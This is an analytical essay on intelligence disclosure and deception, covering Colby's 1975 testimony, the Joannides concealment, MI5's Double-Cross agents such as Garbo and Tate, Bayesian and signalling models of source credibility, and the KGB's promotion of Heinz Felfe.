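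Pike's committee was more interested in money and performance than in scandal. It concluded that the foreign intelligence budget was three or four times what Congress had been told, and it called the executive's cooperation "virtually nonexistent". The committee's chief of staff later conceded that the White House, the State Department and the Defense Department had been more obstructive than the CIA. In January 1976 the House voted 246 to 124 against releasing the report without the President's approval. Schorr passed a copy to the *Village Voice*, which printed it.

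### Did Colby say too little or too much?

Colby supplied the best evidence that he was disclosing selectively to protect the CIA. In the 1988 interview he said he had hoped for "a good resounding stamp of approval" from the Rockefeller Commission. He reasoned that if he gave the congressional committees a broad view of American intelligence, its abuses would look small by comparison. That meant telling them "quite a lot", but not the names of agents. The historian John Prados, writing for the National Security Archive, argues that White House control also suited Colby, because it gave him a respectable reason to withhold documents. Prados calls the whole process "very carefully-contrived" and rejects the idea that Colby gave everything away.

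Helms believed exactly that. In his half of the interviews, which the CIA has also published separately, he says that Colby should have asked President Ford to help him refuse Congress and let the Supreme Court settle the matter. Colby thought a refusal would have failed in court because he saw no good legal basis for one. Helms also repeats Kissinger's story that Ford's advisers were debating whether to send some documents to Congress when Colby said he had already lent them to the committee. The story is second-hand, but the resentment of Colby within the CIA is well documented. President Ford dismissed him in November 1975, and *William Colby*, an assessment by former CIA official Harold Ford, finds that his openness earned him the lasting enmity of many colleagues, especially in the clandestine service.

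These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Colby thought that telling Congress a great deal was the way to save the agency. Prados thinks he may have saved it from abolition. Colby himself doubted that Congress would go that far, but he feared it would ban covert action. He also recalled Kissinger telling him late in 1975 that his strategy had been right after all, though Colby is the only source for this.

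A disclosure can be self-interested without being a limited hangout, since many honest witnesses also hope that candour will help them. How Colby handled his omissions matters more. He told the committee chairmen that he would withhold agents' names, explained why and asked them to agree. They were able to object, and did so over a few names. He did not warn Hersh or Schorr that he was leaving anything out.

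### What came out later

If the disclosures had been a limited hangout, later releases ought to have uncovered something worse that Colby knew and had hidden from investigators. The 2007 release did not, and Robarge points out that most of the file's contents had already appeared in official reports. Some passages were still blacked out, but this is weak evidence of a hidden scandal, since in one memo the CIA had removed words it had made public in 1977.

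The case of George Joannides is more troubling. In 1963 he was a CIA officer in Miami, where he financed and managed the DRE, an anti-Castro group of Cuban students. DRE members had direct contact with Lee Harvey Oswald at least three months before Kennedy's murder, according to Dawn's *CIA had 'ties with Oswald' before JFK assassination*, which summarises reporting by the *Washington Post*. The students knew their CIA contact as "Howard". The agency told the Warren Commission in 1964, and a House committee on assassinations in 1978, that Howard did not exist. In 1998 it told a review board that the name might have been "nothing more than a routing indicator", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports.

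In 1978 the CIA appointed Joannides as its liaison with the House committee without disclosing his connection to the students. In 2014 testimony quoted by the blog Crooks and Liars (2025), the committee's chief counsel, Robert Blakey, said he had asked Joannides about Howard and the DRE, and Joannides had assured him there was no record to be found. Marchetti had predicted a limited hangout before the same committee in August 1978. The plot he described was imaginary, but the agency was deceiving the committee about Joannides.

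The journalist Jefferson Morley had asked for the records on Joannides in July 2003, according to JFK Facts' *Week in Review*. At the request of a House task force, the CIA released a set of them on 3 July 2025, including papers about a false driver's licence in the name of Howard Mark Gebler. According to Axios' *CIA admits shadowy officer monitored Oswald before JFK assassination, new records reveal* (2025), the agency had also misled the Church Committee about its ties to the group. So the 1975 disclosures included at least one false answer, though these reports don't show that Colby knew of it.

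Axios notes that the records add nothing about the shooting itself and do not explain why the CIA hid the connection. In *Submitted Statement*, Hardway (2025), a former investigator for the House committee, accuses the agency of obstructing one inquiry after another for 62 years. He worked on one of the inquiries he says it obstructed, which makes him both well placed and partial. The CIA could have told the same lie to hide something grave about Oswald or only to avoid the embarrassment of having paid people who knew him.

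### Strategic or merely incomplete?

Colby and Joannides both withheld information from investigators, but one difference is whether the investigators knew what was missing. Church knew he was not getting agents' names, and he had asked for specific studies that the White House refused to hand over. He could keep pressing. Blakey thought he had an answer about Howard and had no obvious reason to ask again.

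The cases also differ in whether investigators had sources of evidence beyond the person making the disclosure. Church's committee questioned hundreds of people, inherited the Rockefeller staff's evidence and could publish over the President's objection. On Howard, Blakey depended on a search of CIA files by the man he was unknowingly asking about. An honest but reluctant official may fight over every document, as Colby's colleagues did in 1975, and still leave other witnesses free to contradict him. Someone using a partial disclosure to end an inquiry needs other sources to be unavailable, or needs investigators to believe there is nothing to find in them.

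## How did British wartime double agents win trust with true information?

For most of the Second World War, MI5, the British security service, controlled nearly all of Germany's spies in Britain, so Germany had almost nobody there who could check their reports. Some of the spies had volunteered to work for the British, and others had agreed to after capture. The Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service, trusted many of them for years, largely because so much of what they reported was true.

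The main inside account is *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (Masterman, 1972), by the Oxford historian who chaired the committee that cleared the agents' reports. Masterman claims that for most of the war "we actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country", though he limits this to the years between the fall of France in 1940 and the Allies' return in 1944. He wrote the book as an internal report in the summer of 1945, so he was judging his own work, and he had seen only part of the German evidence. But he is frank about mistakes and luck, and he mentions one probable parachutist, Ter Braak, who stayed free for months before killing himself in Cambridge when his money ran out.

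### Turning the agents

The system began with Owens, an electrical engineer code-named Snow, who had dealt with both sides before the war. The police detained him in September 1939 and brought his German transmitter to his cell in Wandsworth Prison, where he used it to contact Hamburg. According to HistoryNet, a warder who was an amateur radio operator watched him tap out the Morse code.

Between September and November 1940, more than 25 German agents landed in Britain, mostly by parachute or small boat. They carried identity papers based on details Snow had sent the Germans, which helped the British recognise them. MI5 could turn a parachutist only if it caught him before he reported home, very few people saw the capture, he agreed to work to save his life, and MI5 understood his code. Most cases failed on one of these points.

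The British first caught an agent code-named Summer, who told them to expect his friend Tate, partly in return for a promise to spare Tate's life. Tate gave way under interrogation and, as a double agent, exchanged messages with Hamburg from October 1940 until the day before the city fell in May 1945. Summer was less reliable. In January 1941 he nearly strangled his guard and rode off on a motorcycle with a canoe tied to it, hoping to cross the sea, but the motorcycle broke down. After that, MI5 required every agent to have a case officer who monitored his moods as well as his messages.

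MI5 also accepted volunteers whom the Germans had already approached, such as Tricycle, a well-connected Yugoslav. It had much less success with dangles, the seemingly perfect recruits it repeatedly put in the Germans' way. The Germans almost always ignored them. Masterman concluded that a German spymaster wanted above all to discover his agents himself.

### Who decided what to give away

MI5 could not decide alone what its double agents should tell the Germans. If an agent had told them where an aircraft factory was and they had bombed it a week later, nobody would have let MI5 continue. So in September 1940 the directors of intelligence of the army, navy and air force joined the head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, and a senior MI5 officer on the Wireless Board, or W. Board. They accepted responsibility for what the agents passed and left the regular work to a subcommittee, the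 Twenty Committee, named after the Roman numeral XX, a double cross.

The committee met every week from January 1941 to May 1945. HistoryNet quotes initial instructions to keep the agents "sufficiently well fed with accurate information", although Masterman says the committee never received a charter or a directive. Its members came from the armed services, home defence, MI5 and MI6, and each could approve or refuse material for his department.

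Suppose the Germans asked about the aerodrome at Northolt. The agent, or someone standing in for him, went to look at it as cautiously as a real spy would, so that he learned only what a spy could. MI5 drafted a report and sent it to the Air Ministry, which might cross out three-quarters of it. MI5 then made up something to fill the gaps, and the Air Ministry had to approve that too. No message went out without written approval. The case officer also had to make sure that the message fitted everything the agent had said before, and that it neither flatly contradicted the other agents nor agreed with them so closely that it looked suspicious.

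### Choosing the truths

True information did the least harm when the Germans could find it out anyway. They could check an agent's reports against aerial reconnaissance, intercepted radio messages, prisoners, newspapers and neutral embassies, and would soon lose confidence in an agent who contradicted all of these. Masterman remarks that if a flying bomb had hit St Paul's Cathedral, it would have been pointless for an agent to report that it had landed on a cinema in Islington. MI5 also had a captured German handbook on the British army, which showed what the Germans already knew and where they were guessing.

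Other facts were secret but would not stay secret for long. Early in 1945 the Admiralty wanted German submarines to avoid waters where it had too few mines to stop them. Tate had an imaginary friend on a minelayer, and MI5 let him report real submarine losses before the Germans knew what had happened to the boats. Mines had not caused these losses. Red Cross reports of surviving prisoners then confirmed some of the losses. Tate's reports gave away very little and made the friend's stories about nonexistent minefields more believable. A submarine then happened to hit a mine in roughly the right area, and the Germans closed 3,600 square miles of sea to their submarines.

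Some information was accurate but had little military use. For example, the Snark, a Yugoslav domestic servant, reported food prices. The Admiralty was also willing to let agents report new defensive measures shortly before they took effect, because the news might deter an attack.

Slow communications could make valuable true information harmless. Bronx, a diplomat's daughter, wrote to the Germans in secret ink. They realised that a letter would arrive too late to warn them of an invasion, so they gave her a code for telegrams. MI5 could also backdate letters. Masterman mentions backdating as a way to gain time for questioning a new agent, but it would also let a service send an accurate warning after the event and blame the post for the delay.

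Begoum advises services to keep build-up material within an agent's access and to avoid leading the enemy to expect information that they cannot later supply without giving away too much. MI5 had this trouble with Father, a Belgian pilot. He was so well qualified that the Germans sent him searching technical questions about aircraft, and MI5 could not find answers that were both safe and plausible. It solved the problem in June 1943 by having him posted overseas. With other agents, MI5 tried to steer the questions. An agent pressed to describe troops in East Anglia might say that he had heard of important movements in Scotland and offer to go there instead.

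Begoum also tells officers to record exactly what classified information they pass, who cleared it and when, and to get headquarters' approval before attempting any deception. The British kept more than fifty volumes of records on the agent Garbo alone. Such records were useful because several officials might write on an agent's behalf, and they might not remember what he had said six months earlier, whereas a real spy would.

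True observations also protected an agent when a deception ended. MI5 repeatedly used its agents to suggest that Britain was about to invade Norway. At first it expected to lose them when no invasion came, but it usually didn't, because they had reported troops and landing craft and left the Germans to draw the conclusion. The Germans could then suppose that the British had changed their plans, or had fooled an honest spy with dummy boats.

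### Garbo

Garbo, a Spaniard named Juan Pujol, won the Germans' trust before MI5 had given him any facts. He offered to spy for Britain in January 1941. The British turned him down, so he went to the Germans in Madrid and persuaded them that he could get sent to England. In July he went as far as Lisbon and stayed there, writing to the Germans for nine months as if from England, using a guidebook, a map and an out-of-date railway timetable. He never understood British money, and the expenses of his three imaginary subagents did not add up.

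Masterman explains that Garbo succeeded because he told the Germans what they expected to hear and often guessed well. Early in 1942 the British learned that the enemy was making elaborate preparations to intercept a convoy from Liverpool to Malta that Garbo had invented. His first months show that plausible fiction can also earn trust if nobody checks it, but a single blunder could have exposed him at any time. In April 1942 the British smuggled him to England, where MI5 could supply him with facts.

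His imaginary helpers now needed believable lives. One of them lived in Liverpool, where he was likely to see too much of the preparations for the landings in North Africa that November. A spy who failed to report them would have looked incompetent or worse. MI5 therefore invented a long illness and death for him and put an obituary in the *Liverpool Daily Post*, and the Germans sent their sympathy to his widow.

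By the spring of 1944 Garbo claimed to have fourteen active agents and eleven useful contacts, all of them invented. He had been using a radio for a year, and the Germans had sent him a cipher that their own stations used.

The Allies could not hide that they would invade somewhere between Cherbourg and Dunkirk, but they hoped to persuade the Germans that the attack would come later than it did and towards the eastern end of that coast. After landing in Normandy, they wanted the Germans to expect a second, heavier attack in the Pas-de-Calais, the part of France nearest to England. The agents therefore reported a false order of battle, a list of an army's formations and their locations. It included a First United States Army Group in south-east England, which combined a real American army with an imaginary British one.

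On 9 June, three days after the landings, Garbo claimed to have consulted all his agents and sent a long report, which he asked the Germans to pass urgently to their High Command. He said that there had been 75 divisions in Britain on the day of the invasion, although the true number was about 50. He pointed out, accurately, that no part of the First United States Army Group was fighting in Normandy. From this he concluded that Normandy was a diversion and that the main attack would soon follow in the Pas-de-Calais.

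As real divisions reached France, the Germans could confirm from prisoners that the agents had identified them correctly, so they were more willing to believe in the other divisions supposedly still waiting in England. On 11 June Berlin told its office in Madrid that Garbo's reports of the past week "have been confirmed without exception". Two armoured divisions moved towards the Pas-de-Calais soon after his message arrived, and about seven divisions that the Allies had expected to meet in Normandy stayed in the Pas-de-Calais for a fortnight.

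That does not prove that the message held them there. Masterman himself quotes a telegram that the Japanese military attaché in Berlin sent on the same day, predicting a landing around Calais and Dunkirk because a separate army group was waiting in south-east England. He also cites a telephone conversation on 9 June in which Field Marshal Rommel said that the German supreme command expected a big landing further up the coast. The Germans evidently already expected a second attack. False radio signals and dummy landing craft had also encouraged that belief, and the Germans had launching sites for their new weapons to protect in the same area.

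There is better evidence for the agents' gradual influence. A German map of the Allied forces in Britain, dated 15 May 1944, showed the imaginary order of battle. By Masterman's account, it relied largely on the agents' reports, especially those of Garbo and a Polish officer code-named Brutus. Garbo's message probably reinforced a belief that he and the others had spent months creating.

### How the British knew they were believed

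The British could follow much of this because they were reading German radio messages. Masterman refers only to "secret sources", but the foreword to his book explains that interception let the British see how the Germans judged and discussed the agents' reports. They could tell which reports went on to Berlin and whether Berlin accepted them.

The agents helped the codebreakers in return. The code the Germans gave Snow turned out to be the basis of several others. In May 1944 a British department working on what it called the French network of German communications credited about 30 per cent of its success to the traffic of Brutus and another agent, Treasure.

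The case of Brutus shows how much these decrypts mattered. He had led a secret Allied organisation in occupied France until the Germans caught him. They thought they had converted him, and let him "escape" to England to spy for them. He told the British the truth, but MI5 feared that the Germans had expected him to do so. If the Germans thought he was under British control, they would assume the opposite of what he reported, and a false threat to the Pas-de-Calais would point them to Normandy. At first the W. Board wanted to keep him out of military deception as far as possible. It changed its mind in January 1944, after the decrypts showed that the Germans trusted him.

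Without such evidence, a service has to judge whether the enemy trusts its agent from the questions and money the agent receives. The Germans spent about £85,000 on their agents in Britain, and Masterman calls payment a good but rough test of trust. But Begoum points out that a service sometimes keeps running an agent it knows the enemy controls, perhaps to learn what the enemy uses as build-up material. The enemy could mistake this for continued trust.

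Few services can expect feedback as good as this. Britain was an island that German spies could hardly enter unnoticed after June 1940, the double agents and their German controllers used radio, and British codebreakers could read the messages. Masterman thought this combination would not occur again. The British carefully protected the secret that they were reading German messages, at times accepting losses to keep it. Until June 1942, even some members of the Twenty Committee had no official knowledge of the decrypts, so they lacked the best evidence when they debated whether the Germans believed an agent.

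### Costs and disputes

Running a single parachutist as a double agent might take a case officer, a radio operator, two guards, a housekeeper and perhaps another officer with a car. Britain executed some captured spies partly to protect the system. MI5 generally opposed executions, since a live spy was at least useful as a source of reference, but the Germans would have found it strange if all their agents had landed safely.

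The departments disagreed about how much true information was worth giving away to maintain the system. The Admiralty wanted to pass as much as possible, to build up agents for later use. Early in 1942 the army command responsible for home defence asked whether Britain was giving away too much and should drop the agents altogether, leaving the Germans to start again from nothing. MI5's officers complained, on the contrary, that the committee was becoming a board of censors. Masterman came to think that the committee had been right to save the agents for a large deception, but too timid about the lies it let them tell. For years it had worried that undiscovered German spies would contradict the agents.

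The hardest dispute was about the flying bombs that began to hit London in June 1944. Most were falling two or three miles short of Trafalgar Square. If the agents reported mainly those that landed in the north and west, the Germans would think they were overshooting and shorten the range further, so more bombs would fall outside the most crowded districts. The Chiefs of Staff approved the plan. The Cabinet at first refused, because it did not want direct responsibility for deciding which areas the bombs would hit. In mid-August the planners got grudging permission to keep confirming the Germans' belief that they did not need to lengthen the range.

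When rockets followed in September, the agents reported real explosions in central London but gave the times of rockets that had landed five to eight miles short. Over four weeks early in 1945, the average point of impact moved east by about two miles a week. Masterman says that the deception saved many thousands of lives. He bases this on a scientist's estimate of how many more people would have died if the rockets had landed five miles further west, but the estimate does not show how much of the error the agents caused.

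### Why did the German checks fail?

The Germans did compare sources, but MI5 controlled many of the seemingly separate spies. The Germans used Snow's organisation to pay Summer, and gave Tate the address of another double agent, Rainbow, in case he needed help.

The Abwehr's organisation also made double agents harder to expose. Any of its officers could recruit and run an agent, and an officer's reputation, and probably his income, depended on how good that agent seemed. So when Berlin doubted an agent, the officer best placed to investigate was also the agent's strongest defender. Some officers also took money for themselves. In one scheme, Tricycle arranged for the Germans to pay him dollars abroad in exchange for £20,000 in London, which they told Tate to collect. Abwehr officials kept a good part of the dollars. After the war, the British found evidence that some officers had deliberately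 ignored their suspicions because they preferred a disloyal agent to none.

Reports also lost detail as they moved up the hierarchy. A senior officer in Berlin might not know which agent had supplied a fact, let alone whether it contradicted something that agent had written a year before. MI5 once deliberately ran an agent called Scruffy badly, so that the Germans would notice he was a double agent and assume the better-run agents were genuine. The Germans went on trusting Scruffy, and MI5 had to drop the case.

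The checks on MI5's case officers explain their success better than their personal integrity, to which Masterman gives much of the credit. He admits that they could also become obsessed with their own agents. But a case officer in London could not decide alone what to send or whether the Germans still believed it. Other departments had to agree, and decrypted German messages could show that he was wrong. British officers without such checks were no harder to fool, as the Germans showed in the Netherlands when they captured British agents' radios and used them to deceive London.

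## When should true information make a source more believable?

True information should make a source more believable only if a genuine source would be more likely to supply it than a controlled one. The Germans trusted the double agent Garbo because prisoners kept confirming the divisions he had named. But MI5, which controlled him, could get such details right more easily than any real spy, since it only had to ask the army.

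### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the point exact. It is simplest with odds:

odds of a dangle afterwards = odds before × (chance that a dangle would produce this evidence ÷ chance that a genuine source would)

Suppose a service believes that 20% of volunteers of a certain kind are dangles, so the odds that a new one is a dangle are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Its officers check minor details he has given them, such as the name of an embassy's accountant. A genuine source passes each check 90% of the time, because he sometimes misremembers or repeats gossip. A dangle passes 95% of the time, because his own service prepared his material from its files. Each pass multiplies the odds that he is a dangle by 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, and ten independent passes multiply them by about 1.72. This raises the odds to 0.43, a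 probability of 30%, so ten successful checks should make the officers more suspicious of him.

Now suppose that he instead gives them something that damages his own service, such as the identity of a valuable agent in their ministry. Only 30% of genuine sources would do this, because few know anything so important. But only 3% of dangles would, because their service is very reluctant to lose such an agent. The odds that he is a dangle therefore fall to a tenth of what they were, and the probability falls from 20% to about 2.4%.

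| Evidence | Chance from a genuine source | Chance from a dangle | Suspicion, starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes ten minor checks | 35% | 60% | 30% |
| Fails one minor check | 10% | 5% | 11% |
| Makes the costly disclosure | 30% | 3% | 2.4% |
| Never makes it | 70% | 97% | 26% |

The percentages are invented, but the result depends only on the ratio between the two middle columns. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) calls a signal "neutral" if it is equally likely whatever the truth is, and so doesn't change anyone's beliefs. Minor true information is close to neutral evidence about whether a source is controlled, though in this example it makes control slightly more likely.

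Every service checks minor details because these checks are very good at exposing fabricators. Suppose the officers start with a 60% chance that the man is genuine, a 20% chance that he is a dangle and a 20% chance that he is a fabricator, who has a 50% chance of passing each check. After he passes ten checks, they can practically rule out fabrication, which now has a chance below 0.1%. The chance that he is genuine has risen from 60% to 64%, but the chance that he is a dangle has risen from 20% to 36%. The officers are right to feel a little more confident in him, but they could easily miss that the main remaining danger has nearly doubled.

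The disclosure of valuable information looks decisive only because we assumed a 3% chance that the opponent would sacrifice it, and no service has a reliable figure for that chance. If the chance is 15%, suspicion falls to 11%, and if it is 30%, the disclosure has no value as evidence. Begoum remarks that Soviet services would give up valuable information to establish an important double agent, which is a reason not to set the figure near zero.

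The harm a disclosure does to the service that may be controlling the source also matters, and it can differ greatly from the information's value to the service receiving it. Tate's early reports of submarine losses, for instance, were valuable to Germany but did Britain very little harm.

### Sobel's model: why an enemy tells the truth

A dangle's service chooses how he behaves, though the example treats his behaviour as a fixed percentage. Sobel (1985) analyses that choice in *A Theory of Credibility*. He examines when one person should trust another whose motives are uncertain and who can show his reliability only through his actions. He finds that it is worthwhile to build a reputation by consistently supplying accurate and valuable information, and he works out when to "cash in" on it.

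The model has two players, a sender who knows a fact and a receiver who has to act on it. The sender is either a friend, who wants the receiver to get it right, or an enemy, who gains whatever the receiver loses. The receiver knows only the probability that the sender is a friend. In each round, the sender sends a message about a new fact, the receiver acts, and the receiver then finds out whether the message was true. Some rounds may matter more than others, and both players know how much is at stake in each. A friend always tells the truth, so if the sender lies even once, the receiver knows from then on that the sender is an enemy.

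A two-round example is enough to show the logic. In each round, an attack is equally likely to come from the east or the west, and the receiver divides his troops between them. His loss is the square of the share he put in the wrong place, multiplied by the stakes, which are 1 in the first round and X in the second. He starts out 80% sure that the sender is a friend.

1. If an enemy is certain to tell the truth in round one, the receiver can follow the message completely and loses nothing.
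2. He has also learned nothing, since a friend would have sent the same message. In round two he is still 80% sure, so he puts 80% of his troops where the sender tells him to. The enemy lies, and the receiver loses 0.8² × X, or 0.64X.
3. If the enemy lies in round one instead, he gains 1 immediately. But the receiver will now ignore him and divide the troops evenly in round two, which limits the loss to 0.5² × X, or 0.25X.
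4. The enemy therefore does better by telling the truth first whenever 0.64X is greater than 1 + 0.25X, that is, when the second round matters more than about 2.6 times as much as the first.

Above that point every enemy tells the truth in round one, so a true report is a neutral signal in Milgrom's sense and leaves the receiver's suspicion at exactly 20%.

When both rounds matter equally, the enemy has less reason to wait to lie. But if he always lied in round one, a true report would prove that its sender was a friend, so he would want to send a true one. In equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing his strategy, he lies in round one about five times in six. A true first report is now good evidence that the sender is a friend, and it cuts suspicion from 20% to about 4%.

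So the same accurate report can be strong evidence that a source is trustworthy or no evidence at all, depending on what the source could gain later from being believed. Early accuracy is the weakest evidence when that gain is large, which is also when the receiver would most like to rely on it.

The receiver's initial trust also matters. If he starts only 60% sure that the sender is a friend, the second round has to matter about nine times as much as the first before an enemy will always tell the truth in the first round. If it matters less than that, some enemies lie early and give themselves away. A more trusting receiver gets better information at first, but the lie at the end does him more damage.

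The British ran their double agents much as the enemy in Sobel's model would. They could choose when to exploit the trust those agents had built because, unlike the Germans, they knew when the invasion was coming.

A newer model, in Galiani and Mettola La Giglia's 2026 working paper *Le Bureau des Légendes*, adds the agent as a third player with his own interests. Two rival agencies have each coerced him into serving them, and he lasts only while he stays inside a "corridor of survival", the range of beliefs at which both agencies prefer to continue. Galiani and Mettola La Giglia prove that such an arrangement can exist but always collapses in the end, as the agencies update their beliefs, the risks accumulate and the final period approaches. This agrees with Sobel on the danger of the last round, but a service can't use it to work out how long it has. Tate worked for four and a half years,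 and his case was still running when the war ended.

### Unravelling: can an audience treat silence as guilt?

In theory, an audience can also learn a lot from what a source leaves out. *Silence is Safest* (2018), a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, explains the basic reasoning. The firm with the best news will announce it. Everyone then knows that the silent firms have something worse, so the firm with the second-best news announces too, to avoid being confused with those below it. This continues until every firm has disclosed, a process economists call unravelling.

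Milgrom's proof concerns a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product. The salesman may withhold any of them or describe them vaguely, but he may not say anything false. The buyer knows this and understands the salesman's motives, and he buys more when he expects the product to be better.

The proof relies on the fact that the salesman could always reveal everything. He will choose a different report only if it leaves the buyer with at least as good an opinion of the product as the full facts would, so his reports never make the buyer too pessimistic. A buyer who understands the salesman's strategy is right on average, so he could be too optimistic on some occasions only if he were too pessimistic on others. Since the buyer is never too pessimistic, he is never too optimistic either, and the salesman's report has hidden nothing that matters. Milgrom notes that Sanford Grossman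 had made essentially the same argument a year earlier.

The salesman stays honest because the buyer applies "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything missing is as bad as it could be. If a congressional committee could reason this way, a limited hangout would be pointless, because the members would assume the worst about whatever the witness left out.

Milgrom's model assumes that the buyer can verify both the product data and a statement such as "I have reported everything I know." People judging an intelligence source usually can't verify that it has told them everything. Milgrom suggests dropping the assumption by making the number of facts uncertain, but does not pursue the idea.

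In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) used this kind of uncertainty to explain why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change their firm's share price without changing its earnings. In his model, investors cannot tell a manager who has no information from one who is hiding it. According to lecture notes from Duke University (2025), investors therefore can no longer assume that silence means the worst news. The notes describe a similar effect when disclosure is costly, since a manager with fairly good news may keep quiet to save the expense.

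A numerical example shows how much this lets someone with a secret hide. Suppose there is a 75% chance that an official knows a certain fact about his department. The fact can score anything from 0 (ruinous) to 100 (harmless), with every score equally likely. If he doesn't know it, he can't prove that he doesn't. He wants the public to think as well of the department as possible.

In equilibrium, the official speaks if the fact scores above 33 and otherwise keeps quiet. Half of the silent officials know nothing, and their departments average 50. The other half are hiding facts that average about 17. The public cannot tell the two groups apart, so it gives every silent official their combined average of 33. An official whose fact scores 5 therefore looks far better if he stays silent than if he tells the truth, because some silent officials have nothing to hide.

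If the public is 95% sure that he knows something, only facts scoring below about 18 stay hidden. If it is 50% sure, the cutoff rises to 41. A limited hangout tries to lower this percentage. The public usually suspects a secret because something is unexplained, and an admission that explains it makes a further secret seem less likely. The engineer's confession to padding his expenses explained the cash in his account, and Nixon's aides hoped the Segretti story would have the same effect.

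Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no more favourable than the least favourable one he has heard. An inquiry with a few days of hearings can also take in only a limited number of facts, but it rarely knows how many it has missed.

Unravelling is often incomplete in ordinary markets too, even where everyone knows that the information exists. CLS Blue Sky Blog cites a study by Luca and Smith in which the top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and the middling ones the most likely. In another, by Bederson and colleagues, the restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings did not display them. These schools and restaurants may have stayed silent because displaying a good rating suggests a need to do so, and an investigator who always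 treated silence as a sign of guilt would have misjudged them.

Heavier penalties for concealment can lead to more of it. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, studies a seller who must pay damages if he is caught withholding his own estimate of an asset's value. The seller discloses less often when the damages are larger or when he is more likely to be caught. This is plausibly because the buyer receives the damages and will therefore pay more for an asset whose seller has said nothing. The result probably does not apply to a case like Watergate, because Judge Sirica's prison sentences did not compensate anyone for believing a silent witness.

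### Experiments on partial confessions

These models assume audiences that reason well. Peer, Acquisti and Shalvi (2014), in *I cheated, but only a little*, studied how people actually confess and whether others believe them. Participants guessed the results of coin tosses and were paid more for reporting more correct guesses, so they could cheat by inflating the number. The researchers then gave them a chance to confess to all or only some of their cheating.

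Partial confessions were common, especially among people who had cheated as much as the task allowed. People who confessed in part expected to be more believable than if they had confessed to nothing, and they were right. But they had not foreseen that they would feel worse than people who confessed fully or not at all. The same emotional pattern appeared in a laboratory and in a study of confessions that people had made in everyday life.

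The finding on belief supports the main idea behind the limited hangout, that admitting something small can be more convincing than admitting nothing. It is also a warning, because the people judging these partial confessions found them more believable. By Bayes' rule, a small admission should make an audience more suspicious of a larger offence if the worst offenders are especially likely to confess in part. However, the people in the study had no records to check, and the offence was trivial. A committee that can call other witnesses may be harder to convince.

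The emotional finding is a poor test for dangles, though an interrogator might hope to notice the discomfort of a man who has told only half the story. A loyal officer who deceives a foreign service on orders has little to feel guilty about, while a genuine volunteer is betraying his country and may be miserable.

### Where intelligence cases depart from the theory

In Sobel's model, the receiver learns after every round whether the message was true, and a lie ends the sender's credibility. Intelligence officers may never learn that a report was false, or may find an innocent explanation, as the Germans could for the false warnings about Norway. An enemy who can lie without losing credibility need not save the lie for one decisive occasion. Honest sources also make mistakes, so a service that dropped everyone after one false report would lose many of its best sources. In the worked example,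 a failed check actually halved the odds that the source was a dangle.

In the model, an enemy gains only by lying, but a real dangled agent can help his service without ever telling a lie, because the other side's questions reveal what it knows and what it wants. His handlers may never use his credibility to pass a major lie, so the other side can't count on catching him in one.

Bayes' rule allows an analyst to multiply the weights of several checks only if the checks are independent. Ten details from one prepared file count as something closer to one check, whether they support or undermine the source. It is more dangerous to treat agents as separate witnesses when one service controls them all, as the Germans did with agents controlled by MI5.

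The likelihoods are also unstable, because the opponent can learn them. If a service becomes known for trusting anyone who brings a secret that damages the opponent, the opponent has a reason to give up such secrets more often. The 3% in the example then rises, and a disclosure that was once decisive becomes weaker evidence each time.

Finally, the models have one receiver who wants only to be right. An Abwehr officer whose reputation depended on his agent had reason to change his mind less than the formula requires.

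## When do services sacrifice lesser assets to protect a better source?

Services sometimes deliberately give up agents so that a better source will be believed, and they prefer to give up those they can spare.

People also use "sacrifice" for two different acts. A service may let an enemy attack someone because a warning would reveal that it has a source, or it may act on the source's information and stage a false explanation of how it knew. Giving up an agent gives the opponent something true, as feed material does. Letting an attack happen gives the opponent nothing, and those harmed are often outsiders who never learn of the choice, while a staged explanation harms only the opponent if it works.

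### Felfe and LENA

Heinz Felfe worked for West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, for ten years and was a KGB agent throughout. For six of those years he was deputy chief of a section that countered Soviet espionage. The CIA's *KGB Exploitation of Heinz Felfe* (1969), a secret study that the agency released in 2019, describes how the KGB set up whole operations to advance his career.

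The most important operation used Günther Hofe, an East German publisher and politician whom the BND called LENA. Hofe had been giving the West political information for years. Early in 1954, a few months after Felfe moved to headquarters, Hofe reported that the KGB had recruited him to build a spy network in Bonn, with agents in the Foreign Office, the Chancellor's Office and the Press Office. That made him a double agent against the Soviets, so the case went to Felfe. Felfe always maintained it was a genuine BND operation, but the CIA's analysts found this inconceivable and believed the KGB had controlled Hofe from the start.

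Hofe's Soviet case officers appeared to gossip freely, and he identified several real agents of Soviet military intelligence and the East German service through them, along with a few KGB agents. He also brought back addresses, telephone numbers and car registrations from the KGB's headquarters at Karlshorst in East Berlin. These details were accurate, though many had already turned up in cases the West had exposed.

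In return, the KGB got a way to put questions to the West German government. Hofe's network needed build-up material to survive, and Bonn had no procedure for clearing any. Felfe obtained a statement from the Federal Attorney General that anything the other side demonstrably knew was no longer secret. After that, a KGB officer only had to tell Hofe that the Soviets already had a subject covered, and Felfe could argue for releasing information about it. As officials debated what to release, Felfe learned the information they had to withhold and passed it to the KGB himself. The KGB could also have Hofe report its interest in some official, which gave Felfe a reason to search West German and Allied files for the man's name. At a later meeting, the KGB officer would say he had lost interest.

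One of Felfe's colleagues reviewed Hofe's case in late 1955 and decided it was a fraud, but he could not say what its purpose was. Felfe's contact in the CIA was also puzzled, because the Soviets seemed to be giving away good leads for very little. The only real spy in Hofe's network was a sick and incompetent man in the Press Office who went through the waste baskets. Both sceptics missed the KGB's gain because they looked only at Hofe's case, and the gain came through Felfe.

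In other cases, the service gave up more. The BND, the CIA and the West German security service jointly investigated a Soviet military intelligence officer named Sokolov, hoping he would defect when they rounded up his agents. The West Germans arrested five agents and identified about 200 other suspects, but Sokolov never defected. The KGB paid Felfe a rare bonus for his part in what looked like a Western success. The CIA analysts inferred that the KGB had willingly sacrificed the five agents. It had learned how the Western agencies worked together and obtained evidence against Sokolov, who may really have been ready to defect.

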